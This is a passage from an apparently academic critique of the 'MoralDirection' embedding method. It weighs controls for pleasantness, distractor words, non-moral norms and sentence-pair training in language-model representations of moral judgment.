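van der Togt and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used PCA to compute the axes. In the newspaper articles and in a collection of Wikipedia articles, less similar sets also tended to give a larger first component. In two collections of book reviews, the tendency was absent or slightly reversed. The pleasant and unpleasant seed verbs of the MoralDirection are about as dissimilar as two groups of verbs can be on the ranking that supplied them, so one might expect a large first component from that alone,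 though the book reviews are a warning against treating this as a law.

Even word lists with the same label can give different results. Antoniak and Mimno took six lists of female words from earlier studies and measured how close each was to the average of a list of unpleasant words. The six results were similar in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels but differed widely in embeddings trained on reviews of history and biography. A finding about "female words" in the history and biography reviews would therefore depend on which list the researcher used.

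A more direct control for the MoralDirection would be a seed set of the same size and grouping, in the same templates, that contrasts something other than good and bad. Schramowski and colleagues did not include one. Because the templates need verbs, the set could contrast cooking with office work, using 24 verbs such as *simmer* and *knead*, 24 such as *invoice* and *photocopy*, and 16 that belong to neither group. Human raters would have to find the two groups equally pleasant, since otherwise the axis might predict approval because of a difference in pleasantness.

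If the first component of this set also explained about 25 per cent of the variance, any two groups of verbs would produce a share like the original one. A share nearer 15 per cent would suggest that BERT represents the contrast between the original groups unusually strongly, whether they differ in morality or in pleasantness. The correlation with the human ratings should be near zero in both cases. If it were not, something in the templates or the embeddings would be producing the agreement regardless of the verbs.

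### Irrelevant words that take over the axis

An irrelevant word can determine the first component if it changes the vectors enough. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* for several methods that try to find out what a language model knows without labelled answers. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, two versions of each film review, one ending by calling the review's sentiment positive and the other by calling it negative. They recorded the model's internal activity as a vector for each version, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other and ran PCA on the differences. The first component separated favourable from unfavourable reviews well.

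They then added "Banana" to the end of both versions of a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" to the end of both versions of the rest. The first component now separated banana reviews from shed reviews, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The model still represented sentiment, because the reviews also grouped by sentiment in a plot of the first three components, though less prominently than by the added word.

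This is a little surprising, because the same word ends both versions and subtraction ought to remove it. The difference for review i with final word w can be written as

ℓ + r_i + k_w,

where ℓ is the general effect of changing "negative" to "positive", r_i depends on how well that change suits the review, and k_w on how the change interacts with the final word. Whatever the word adds equally to both versions cancels, and centring removes ℓ. PCA then finds whichever of r_i and k_w varies more, so the interaction k_w must have been the larger. The averaged embeddings behind the MoralDirection contain an interaction of the same kind, between the verb and the question.

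The even split between the two words made the takeover easier. If a proportion q of the texts has one value of a feature and the rest have another value a distance D away, the feature contributes a variance of q(1 − q)D². This is 0.25D² for an even split but only 0.0475D² if 5 per cent of the texts differ from the rest, so a distractor that rare contributes less than a fifth as much variance.

The MoralDirection's seed set is fairly close to the even split. If the 24 pleasant and 24 unpleasant verbs lie D apart on some feature and the other 16 lie halfway between them, that feature adds 0.1875D² to the variance, three quarters of the maximum. This applies to any feature that separates the two groups, including pleasantness, grammar and physical force.

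Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distractor. They added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, positive or negative at random, and the first component tracked her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They point out that the component may not represent an opinion at all, since it could simply reflect whether Alice's word matches the label at the end. Both explanations predict exactly the same grouping, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. Moral approval and pleasantness are almost as hard to separate among the seed verbs.

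The added text did not always determine the first component. In a task about the topic of a text, Chinchilla's first component still gave the correct answer, and the second reflected the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before it had the same effect. In another experiment, Alice gave no view on the text itself, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. PCA still mostly found the correct topic.

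Ordinary changes of wording can also affect the results. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla whether answers to difficult factual questions were true, first with a plain template and then with an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. PCA was noticeably more accurate on the same questions and answers with the instruction. They argue that there is no principled way to decide which template to use when measuring the model's knowledge. The same objection applies to the question templates of the MoralDirection.

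A method that looks for something more specific than variance can still have these problems. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which assigns a probability to each of two opposite answers and penalises both indecision and probabilities that don't add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both requirements perfectly. The method can give one answer probability 1 and the other 0 when a question has the property, and swap them when it doesn't. In the experiment with the added words, many runs of the method found the distinction between banana and shed instead of sentiment. For the same reason, requiring "I should steal" and "I should not steal" to receive opposite scores would not be enough to single out morality.

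These experiments also show that PCA can miss information that is present. With T5-11B, an older model, every unsupervised method performed at about chance on the topic task, but a classifier trained on the correct answers solved it. PCA may have missed information in random set 3 too. Training a classifier on human ratings of the set's 64 verbs and testing it on new verbs would be a better way to find out.

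## Controls for sentiment and for non-moral norms

Pleasantness is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because people mostly find wrong acts unpleasant to think about and right ones pleasant. Experiments since the MoralDirection work, nearly all on other models, suggest that language models have a strong general scale from good to bad and rely on it heavily when they judge conduct. The models also encode which matters are moral, but this information seems largely separate from that scale.

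### Evaluation in human ratings and in language models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm to cold, soft to hard and ugly to beautiful. Three dimensions summarised dozens of these scales with little loss of information. The main one was evaluation (good against bad), followed by potency (strong against weak) and activity (active against passive). Later surveys found much the same dimensions in many countries.

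Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this structure in Google's Gemma 3 models. They used 301 words and 28 scales from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. For each scale, they built an axis in the model's word embeddings by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as *good* and *bad*. A word's score was the cosine between its vector and the axis. The correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

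In a PCA of the table of scores, three components together held 40 to 55 per cent of the variance. If the scales were unrelated, three components would hold 11 per cent, or at most about 18 per cent with sampling noise. The first component was evaluation in all three sizes of Gemma.

In the human survey, the first component had *fraud* and *thief* near one end and *graceful* and *peace* near the other, though being graceful is hardly a virtue. The scales most closely related to this component were bad to good and sick to healthy. So the main dimension of human word ratings already mixes moral, aesthetic and medical goodness, and a model trained on human writing could easily have learned the same mixture.

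The PCA used only scores on scales that researchers had chosen, so it doesn't show that evaluation is the largest component of raw embeddings. If most scales have a good end and a bad end, evaluation will come first for the same reason that opposed seed verbs produce a large first component. Scores on two axes u and v can also correlate when the axes are perpendicular. The covariance of the scores is uᵀSv, where S is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, and it need not be zero if the vectors vary mainly along a few directions.

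Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, dealt with the second problem by running PCA on the axes as well as on the scores. They used 360 words, 32 scales and vectors from the middle layers of two Llama models. Three components explained over 70 per cent of the variance in the scores. For the axes, three components explained over 45 per cent in the smaller model and over 33 per cent in the larger, whereas they would explain about 9 per cent if the axes were perpendicular. Anisotropy may still account for some of the excess, since differences between random words would not be perfectly perpendicular either.

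The overlap between scales also affects the models' answers. When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word's vector towards *beautiful*, the model's answers shifted on other scales too, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes.

PCA can find a pleasantness axis directly in sentence embeddings. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used part of the ETHICS benchmark in which workers had ranked short scenarios by pleasantness. In one pair, the narrator eats either an apple or a laundry capsule. Freire and colleagues rescaled every coordinate to the same variance and ran PCA. They used the workers' rankings only to decide which end of the first component was pleasant and where to set the threshold.

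With an OpenAI encoder, the first component identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.9 per cent of pairs. A BERT model trained on the rankings had scored 74.6 per cent. The OpenAI result isn't typical, as it was one of the better ones among 14 encoders and five prompts. Freire and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the data is a form of supervision, because the benchmark's makers collected scenarios that differ in pleasantness.

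This procedure is close to the one used to find the MoralDirection, so its pleasantness axis could serve as the missing baseline for the 966 moral pairs from another part of ETHICS. The MoralDirection identified the better statement in 84 per cent of those pairs.

### Removing pleasantness from the correlation

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities agree after one removes what a third can predict. To apply it here, one would fit a straight line that predicts the axis scores from pleasantness, fit another that predicts the moral ratings from pleasantness, and correlate the errors of the two predictions. With a for the axis, m for moral ratings and v for valence, the formula is

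r(a, m given v) = (r_am − r_av·r_mv) / √((1 − r_av²)(1 − r_mv²)).

In this invented example, the axis correlates with moral ratings at 0.78, as in the student study, and with valence at 0.75. Moral ratings and valence correlate at 0.85.

1. The numerator is 0.78 − 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.1425.
2. The denominator is √(0.4375 × 0.2775) = 0.348.
3. The partial correlation is 0.1425/0.348, or about 0.41.

The axis would then have a little moral content beyond pleasantness. Pleasantness alone would explain 72 per cent of the variation in moral ratings, and adding the axis would raise this to 77 per cent. The same formula gives a partial correlation of 0.26 between the axis and pleasantness after controlling for morality, so neither morality nor pleasantness alone would fully account for the axis.

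Schramowski and colleagues published no pleasantness ratings for their phrases, so nobody can yet replace the invented figures with real ones. A replication would also have to measure pleasantness very accurately. If the valence ratings are noisy, the calculation removes only part of the influence of pleasantness, and the rest looks like an effect of morality. If 90 per cent of the variance in the ratings is genuine and the rest is noise, correcting for the noise lowers the partial correlation from 0.41 to 0.26. If only 82 per cent is genuine, the correction lowers it almost to zero.

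Noise in the moral ratings has the opposite effect. If 90 per cent of the variance in both sets of ratings is genuine, the corrected figure is 0.38. Still, a word list such as AFINN would be a risky source of valence scores, because it rates words one by one, and "kill time" is much less unpleasant than "kill".

The uncertainty in the partial correlation also depends on how many of the phrases are independent. With 117 independent phrases, a partial correlation of 0.41 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.55. If the phrases amount to only 24 independent items, one per verb, the interval is about zero to 0.70.

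### Phrases that separate morality from pleasantness

Choosing phrases whose moral and valence ratings are less correlated would be more effective than correcting for the correlation afterwards. If the ratings correlate at 0.85, separating their effects takes about 3.6 times as many phrases as it would if they were uncorrelated. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type of phrase | Example | Position on a moral axis | Position on a pleasantness axis |
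|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant but wrong | Enjoying a beach holiday on stolen savings | Low | Fairly high |
| Painful but right | Telling a widow how her husband died | High | Low |
| Wrong but dull | Backdating an invoice | Low | Middle |
| Bad luck with nobody to blame | Catching pneumonia | Middle | Low |
| Good luck without merit | Finding a rare stamp in the attic | Middle | High |

People would have to rate every phrase for both qualities, since the labels in the table are only guesses. The phrases about luck are especially useful because they don't describe conduct, but they don't fit the original templates. "Should I catch pneumonia?" has an obvious answer that has nothing to do with ethics. All the phrases should therefore be scored as plain statements, without a question.

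Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023), in *Value as Semantic Embedding*, tried to extract moral value and hedonic value (how good something is for oneself) as separate scales from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 embeddings, and compared both with an unrelated attribute. The two kinds of value were distinct from that attribute but closely entangled with each other. Among the cases of luck they examined, "winning the lottery" received a high moral score and "losing my wallet" a low one.

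The valence reading predicts this result. Neither event involves a choice that one could praise or condemn, so a morality score should have put both near the middle. The comparison with an unrelated attribute rules out the explanation that the encoder cannot distinguish any two qualities. The result comes from a different encoder than the one used for the MoralDirection, but testing a few such phrases would show whether the MoralDirection produces the same error.

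### Moral value against good grammar and high prices

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) later studied the same problem in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 68 sentences in which moral and grammatical quality varied independently. For example, a sentence about donating a kidney to a stranger and one about selling counterfeit cancer medication each appeared in a correct version and in versions with more and more errors. Separate groups of people rated morality and grammar, with 41 ratings per sentence for each. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.05, so readers easily distinguished moral from grammatical quality.

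Cho and colleagues then built an axis for each kind of value. For morality, they subtracted the embeddings of phrases such as "morally wrong" and "unethical" from those of phrases such as "morally virtuous" and "ethical". For grammar, they did the same with phrases such as "ungrammatical" and "grammatical". The table gives the correlations between the sentences' positions on these axes and the human ratings, for one encoder from OpenAI and one from Google.

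| Encoder and axis | Human moral ratings | Human grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moral axis | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI, grammar axis | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Google, moral axis | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Google, grammar axis | 0.59 | −0.09 |

The grammar axes show that naming an axis after the words that define it can be misleading. The researchers defined these axes with unambiguous phrases about grammar, but in both encoders the axes predict morality far better than they predict grammar. Presumably "well written" and "poorly written" differ in general goodness as well as in literal meaning, and the difference in goodness has the larger effect for these sentences.

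The entanglement doesn't extend to every kind of value. Cho and colleagues wrote another 68 sentences that each pair a good or bad deed with a cheap or expensive object, such as a watch. In the OpenAI encoder, the sentences' positions on the moral and price axes were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). But in the Google encoder, the price axis correlated more strongly with moral ratings (0.62) than with actual prices (−0.13).

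Partial correlations can be calculated from published numbers, using the OpenAI grammar axis as a rough measure of general goodness. Positions on the moral and grammar axes correlate at 0.80. After controlling for the grammar axis, the moral axis still correlates with human moral ratings at about 0.63, whereas the grammar axis correlates with them at only about 0.07 after controlling for the moral axis. A moral axis built from explicitly moral phrases therefore appears to capture something beyond general goodness, at least in this encoder.

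The figure of 0.63 is probably too high, because the grammar axis is a noisy measure of general goodness and Cho and colleagues had no pleasantness ratings for the sentences. It also doesn't apply directly to the MoralDirection, which comes from violent and friendly verbs rather than from words like *ethical*.

Entangled embeddings need not lead to confused answers. When Cho and colleagues asked models to rate the sentences, the moral and grammar ratings from GPT-3.5 correlated at 0.58, but those from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correlated at 0.12 or less, close to the human figure. They also removed the moral direction from the internal activity of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, and the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This suggests that the moral direction had been interfering with the price ratings.

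### Moral judgment against other norms in 14 models

Etiquette and prudence are closer to morality than good grammar and high prices are, because they also set standards for how people ought to behave. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) compared moral judgment with judgment by such standards in 14 text-generating models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

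The researchers wrote minimal pairs, each consisting of two phrases that differ by only a few words, one better than the other by some standard. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which standard the researchers had in mind. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed on both the better phrase and the general kind of standard.

| Kind of pair | Number kept | Better version | Worse version |
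|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (the person's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting it |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking them |
| Epistemic (reasoning and evidence) | 24 | Verifying a statistic before citing it | Trusting it |
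| Descriptive (nobody's conduct) | 40 | A harvest after steady rain | A harvest after severe drought |

On a scale from 0 to 3, annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs an average of 0.2. These pairs therefore separate moral from non-moral standards much more clearly than the MoralDirection's seed set, where nobody rated the verbs for different kinds of standard.

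Liga and colleagues put each phrase into two frames, one ending in "is morally" and one ending in "is". The score was the total probability the model gave to 14 positive next words, such as *good* and *acceptable*, minus the total for 14 negative ones. They measured which attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones, affect this score.

The measurement has four steps.

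1. Run the model on the worse phrase, but copy the output of one head from the run on the better phrase.
2. Record how far the verdict moves. That is the head's effect on this pair.
3. Divide the size of each head's effect by the sum for all heads, so that the shares for each pair add up to 1.
4. Compare the share that a chosen set of heads has on moral pairs with its share on pairs about other norms.

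For the last step, the researchers took the ten heads in each model that had appeared most strongly associated with morality on 73 earlier pairs. A ratio of 1 means that these heads contribute the same share for moral and non-moral norms, and a ratio well above 1 would indicate specialisation in morality. Before seeing any results, the researchers had decided to treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful specialisation.

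With "morally" in the frame, the pooled ratio over the 14 models was 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads that had seemed most tied to morality were therefore just as important for judging manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Replacing their output with its average removed a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase. The effect was at least as large on the other norms as on morality. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, which the researchers had not written, the same replacement removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Replacing the output of ten random heads removed 1 to 3 per cent.

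The heads also worked on phrases about good and bad fortune. The researchers added 58 pairs, such as winning and losing a village raffle, that describe things happening to a person rather than anyone's conduct. Without "morally" in the frame, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about non-moral norms (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.09). With the word, their share was slightly larger for the norms (1.11). Three language models, rather than the human annotators, checked the fortune pairs, so this result is somewhat less secure than the main one. It still suggests that the shared machinery handles good and bad in general, not only rules of conduct.

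Adding a single direction to a model's internal vectors could also make its verdicts more favourable on moral, other normative and descriptive phrases alike. Liga and colleagues found this in all 14 models. They computed the direction from non-moral norms only, by averaging the difference between the model's internal vectors for acceptable and unacceptable phrases, and added it while the model judged new phrases. A direction computed from moral pairs alone had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the non-moral one (20 to 44 degrees apart).

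The models nevertheless identified the standard at issue. When Liga and colleagues asked them to complete "is a matter of" after five examples, the most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The information is available even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The researchers also wrote pairs about the same harm to oneself and to someone else, such as driving without fastening one's own seatbelt or one's child's. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90 per cent of the time.

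This information had only a small influence on the verdicts. Removing or replacing the direction that carries it lowered the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested, and had less or no effect on other norms. The models seem to encode that theft is a moral matter, but to evaluate it mostly by the same process as a rude remark.

The case for a shared mechanism has one significant gap. When models had to choose between phrases labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had more effect than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of 14 models for moral pairs and 7 of 14 for the other pairs. The heads may matter mainly for answers expressed in words like *good* and *wrong*.

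### What carries over to sentence embeddings

Liga and colleagues studied attention heads and mean-difference directions in models that generate text, not PCA of sentence embeddings. Their ratios therefore do not measure the MoralDirection, and BERT may organise its vectors differently. Their mean-difference directions are the most comparable to the MoralDirection, because the first component of two opposed groups of verbs should lie near the line between the group averages.

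One could therefore compare norms using the original method. A seed set for prudence might contrast verbs such as *budget* and *rehearse* with verbs such as *squander* and *procrastinate*. Even if two samples of 64 verbs had the same true axis, sampling error alone would typically put their directions about 17 degrees apart. If the prudence axis lay 20 degrees from the MoralDirection, there would be little reason to call one of them moral and the other prudential. At 44 degrees the difference would probably be real, though the two axes would still measure mostly the same thing.

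The distinction between a verdict and its subject also shows why a specifically moral axis is harder to obtain than it sounds. As an invented example, suppose an encoder had just two relevant coordinates, one for how good something is and one for whether it is a moral matter.

| Phrase | Goodness | Moral matter |
|---|---|---|
| Donating blood | 1 | 1 |
| Robbing a shop | −1 | 1 |
| Winning a raffle | 1 | 0 |
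| Having a toothache | −1 | 0 |

A score along any direction in this space has the form p × goodness + q × moral matter. It puts donating blood 2p above robbing a shop, and winning a raffle 2p above having a toothache, so no choice of p and q can separate right from wrong while scoring good and bad luck the same. The embeddings would contain enough information to tell a crime from a toothache, but the space would have no moral axis. A moral axis would require another coordinate, on which donating and robbing differ but the raffle and the toothache do not.

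One could build a pleasantness direction from phrases about luck and subtract from the MoralDirection its component along that direction. If the remainder still predicted moral ratings of new phrases, the MoralDirection would contain something specifically moral. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.94, only about a third of the MoralDirection's unit length would remain, so the test would need many phrases.

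Liga and colleagues first compared moral pairs with control pairs about things like the weather, which had a different frame and different answer words. By that comparison, 442 of the 512 heads in a small Llama model had significantly larger effects on moral pairs, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large as on the controls. When they instead used non-moral norms with the same frame and answer words as controls, the ratio fell to 1.03. Most heads had looked moral because the moral prompts differed from the first controls in several ways at once.

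Wording caused a similar problem in another part of the study. Some of the models' internal features (directions that a separate network learned to describe the models' activity) seemed to detect moral content but responded mostly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. They were nearly as active after "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as after prompts about moral subjects. If a control set for the MoralDirection used different templates from the moral set, the two could likewise differ for reasons unrelated to morality.

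### Finer moral distinctions

Embeddings might represent morality as several distinctions rather than one axis. Moral foundations theory, which several of these studies use, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each with a corresponding vice. A pleasantness scale alone could not distinguish cruelty from cheating. If these categories formed separate groups in an ordinary encoder's embeddings, that would be evidence of moral organisation beyond good and bad.

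Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, looked for such groups in about 35,000 tweets that annotators had labelled with the ten virtues and vices. They trained a sentence encoder on the tweets in two ways. Without labels, the encoder learned to recognise slightly altered versions of the same tweet, and a plot of the embeddings showed no discernible moral groups. With labels, it learned to place tweets that shared a virtue or vice close together and others further apart, and clear groups appeared. Park and colleagues conclude that human labels are necessary.

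That conclusion is a little too strong, because a two-dimensional plot can hide groups that are separable in the full embeddings. A classifier trained on the unlabelled embeddings would be a better test. Still, these categories did not emerge as a prominent structure without labels.

The distinction between good and bad remained a major division even when the encoder was trained with labels. The simple average of the published similarities was about 0.36 for two different vices, about 0.30 for a virtue and its own opposite, and about 0.14 for a virtue and an unrelated vice. *Care* was closer to *harm* than to *cheating*, so the encoder represented the subject of a tweet as well as whether it was about a virtue or a vice. Because the training explicitly rewarded both distinctions, these figures reflect what the encoder learned from the labels rather than what it already contained.

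Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, built a fairness axis in GPT-3.5 embeddings without retraining the model. He placed sentences about fair and unfair conduct along the axis and grouped neighbouring sentences into a network. The fair and unfair sentences formed two distinct parts of the network, and Fitz concluded that the model had developed a moral dimension.

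The fairness axis is a sum of five contrasts, including "it was joyous" versus "it was sad" and *beneficial* versus *harmful*. It therefore defines fairness partly by pleasantness, and there is no control for this. The corpus also had equal numbers of clearly fair and clearly unfair sentences, which would tend to form two groups on any scale from good to bad.

A distinction between styles of moral reasoning would be harder to explain by pleasantness. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) presents the same scenarios with a question about either a social rule or outcomes, and balances acceptable and unacceptable cases across the two types of question. In three models, Shi found one direction that tracked the type of question and another that tracked acceptability, and positions on the two were almost uncorrelated.

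Part of that separation may come from vocabulary. On the benchmark questions, the classifier for question type was always right, but so were simple classifiers that only counted words. On 32 newly written items, it got 19 right (59 per cent), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A hand-made keyword detector scored 75 per cent. Adding the question-type direction to a model's activity did change its judgments, but the direction may represent how someone asked the question more than a way of reasoning about it.

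Liga and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies of moral concepts inside text-generating models. Reblitz-Richardson reports that representations of different moral concepts share a component. A general scale from good to bad would also produce a shared component, so one would need to check whether non-moral concepts such as *health* and *beauty* share it too. Yu and colleagues traced moral foundations across 14 models and contrasted them with social norms. Theirs is the only earlier study in Liga and colleagues' review that compares moral content with another kind of norm.

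## Controls that change the encoder

With the same MoralDirection seed verbs and questions, the first component predicts human moral ratings very well in some encoders and not at all in others. Often the only difference between two such encoders is a short round of extra training on sentence pairs.

### Older encoders

With the chosen verbs, the first component explains 25.64 per cent of the variance in BERT and 12.11 per cent in the older Universal Sentence Encoder. Schramowski and colleagues ran a random-verb baseline only for BERT, so it is unclear whether the older encoder's figure is higher than random verbs would produce.

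The 2019 preprint by Schramowski and colleagues lists scores for individual verbs on both encoders, and these are more informative. On the older encoder's first component, *smile*, *greet* and *cheer* lie at the good end, so the axis is recognisably similar to BERT's. But *travel* comes fifth, with a score of 0.27 (signs reversed here so that higher is better), while *volunteer* and *thank* both score about 0.15, so the axis looks more like pleasantness than morality. BERT scores *volunteer* clearly above *travel*, but it does worse on "help old people", which gets less than half the score of "love my work". The older encoder ranks "help old people" first.

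The researchers also embedded each sentence by averaging the GloVe vectors of its words, which are fixed for each word, and found only a weak correlation with human ratings. They apparently used the yes-or-no score, which is a poor test of word vectors. In an averaged embedding, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not" differ almost entirely through the words *yes*, *no* and *not*. The score therefore depends on whether the words of the question resemble *yes* more than *no* and *not*, which has little to do with good conduct.

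PCA would be a fairer test of GloVe. In an averaged embedding, a verb contributes the same vector whatever the other words are, so the verb and template do not interact. After averaging over the ten templates and centring, only the bare verbs' vectors remain, multiplied by a constant, so the questions could not affect the axis. If the first component of these vectors predicted the ratings of single verbs about as well as BERT's does, most of BERT's axis would come from vocabulary. That is quite possible, because the group's original search for pleasant and unpleasant verbs also used fixed word vectors and put *smile* and *murder* near opposite ends.

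### The same networks before and after sentence training

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) made a much better comparison in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They repeated the MoralDirection analysis in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, using machine translations of the verbs and questions. They tested one BERT-like network for each language and two multilingual networks, mBERT and XLM-R. At first they averaged the word vectors each network produced for a question. Later they gave XLM-R and the single-language networks extra training on sentence pairs. The table shows the correlation between the first component's scores and the ratings from Schramowski and colleagues' online study.

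| Encoder | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, no sentence training | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, no sentence training | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| One network per language, no sentence training | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| One network per language, after sentence training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

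Without sentence training, ten of the 15 correlations are within 0.2 of zero, about what an unrelated axis would typically give if the rated phrases amount to 24 independent items. After training, the lowest correlation is 0.74, and the English network's correlation rose from −0.13 to 0.86. Averaging word vectors can't be the cause of the poor results without training, because Sentence-BERT also averages them by default.

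These results are evidence against the idea that the choice of verbs is enough to produce the axis. Every network received the same two opposed groups of verbs, but in most cases the first component followed some other difference. Hämmerl and colleagues describe value judgements as the most salient differences among the templated verbs, but this was usually false for networks without sentence training. The larger difference may have been how common a verb is, or how many pieces the network splits it into. Hämmerl and colleagues don't report how much of the variance each component explains, so it is hard to say how dominant that difference was.

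The results also qualify the claim that BERT learned the axis from ordinary text. Schramowski and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, and describe the underlying language model as trained without supervision. That is true of BERT itself, but Sentence-BERT was trained further on sentence pairs that people had labelled. These labels recorded which sentences contradict each other and did not rate conduct as right or wrong.

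A larger language model doesn't necessarily give a better axis either. Hämmerl and colleagues' sentence-trained English model, the smaller version of BERT, had a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the large version of Sentence-BERT. With so few independent phrases, the gap could be sampling error.

### What the sentence training rewards

The training data, MNLI, consist of about 433,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. To take an invented example, "The clerk thanked a customer" entails "The clerk spoke to someone" and contradicts "The clerk insulted every customer".

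Hämmerl and colleagues used a ranking loss, a penalty that falls as the encoder gets better at picking out the right partner for a sentence. For a sentence a with the entailed partner p, the penalty is

−log( exp(s·cos(a, p)) / Σⱼ exp(s·cos(a, cⱼ)) ),

where the candidates cⱼ include p and the partners of all the other sentences in the same batch, and s is a fixed multiplier, usually 20. The fraction behaves like the probability of choosing p. The standard training script that they followed also adds the contradicting sentences as wrong candidates. With their batches of 128, that makes 256 candidates for each sentence.

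Suppose that the right partner has a cosine of 0.9 with a, its contradiction has a cosine of 0.8, and the other 254 candidates have cosines of 0.1. The right partner then gets a probability of 88 per cent, the contradiction gets 12 per cent, and the other candidates together get less than 0.01 per cent. Training pushes each wrong candidate away in proportion to its probability, so nearly all of the push is on the contradiction.

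Networks that learn by predicting missing words often give opposites such as *love* and *hate* similar vectors, because they fit into the same sentences. A contradiction tends to share its topic and many of its words with the first sentence, so an encoder trained to reject contradictions must use the detail that makes the two incompatible. Many such details are morally neutral, such as whether a door is open or closed. But training on contradictions between praise and blame, or kindness and cruelty, would increase the same differences that separate the seed verbs.

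### Did the training expose the axis or supply it?

One explanation is that the network already contained the contrast between good and bad, and sentence training made it the first principal component. The other is that the network learned the contrast from the contradictions in the training data. An invented set of verb vectors illustrates the first explanation. The figures are variances, and "everything else" consists of many directions, each with a variance of 2 or less.

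| Difference among the verbs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Common against rare | 20 | 5 |
| Good against bad | 3 | 12 |
| Everything else | 77 | 77 |

Training has halved the distances between common and rare verbs and doubled those between good and bad ones, so the first variance is a quarter of what it was and the second is four times as large. The first component, which used to separate common verbs from rare ones, now separates good from bad and accounts for 12/94, or 13 per cent, of the variance. Stretching could not have produced this variance if good and bad verbs had not differed at all before training.

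Some networks clearly had the contrast before sentence training. Without that training, the averages from Chinese BERT gave 0.70, and those from mBERT gave 0.65 in English and 0.62 in Chinese. Sentence training added only 0.10 to the Chinese BERT figure. Learning to predict text can therefore produce a first principal component close to approval without any labelled contradictions, though not reliably.

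There is also some evidence that the training supplied part of the axis. The five single-language networks had learned from different texts, and before sentence training they gave very different results. After training on translations of the same sentence pairs, their scores for the rated phrases correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.92, which is mostly higher than their correlations with people. The English and Czech networks, for instance, correlate with human ratings at 0.86 and 0.81, and with each other at 0.92. The partial correlation formula gives

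(0.92 − 0.86 × 0.81) / √((1 − 0.86²)(1 − 0.81²)) ≈ 0.75

for their agreement once human opinion is removed. So the two networks depart from human opinion in much the same way. Noise in the ratings is too small to explain this, because with 234 participants the sampling error for each phrase is at most about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The shared departures could come from the shared training pairs, but they could equally come from associations that words have in both languages. A scale of pleasantness would produce them too.

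Another version of XLM-R shows that training can supply an axis. Its makers trained it to imitate an English Sentence-BERT, so that a sentence and its translation would get nearly the same vector. Its first component correlates with the ratings at 0.81 to 0.85 in all five languages, and its scores in the different languages correlate with one another at 0.96 to 0.98. Hämmerl and colleagues think this similarity to English is artificial, and they are surely right. The Czech result of 0.85 is very weak evidence about norms in Czech texts, because the network learned its Czech vectors by copying an English model.

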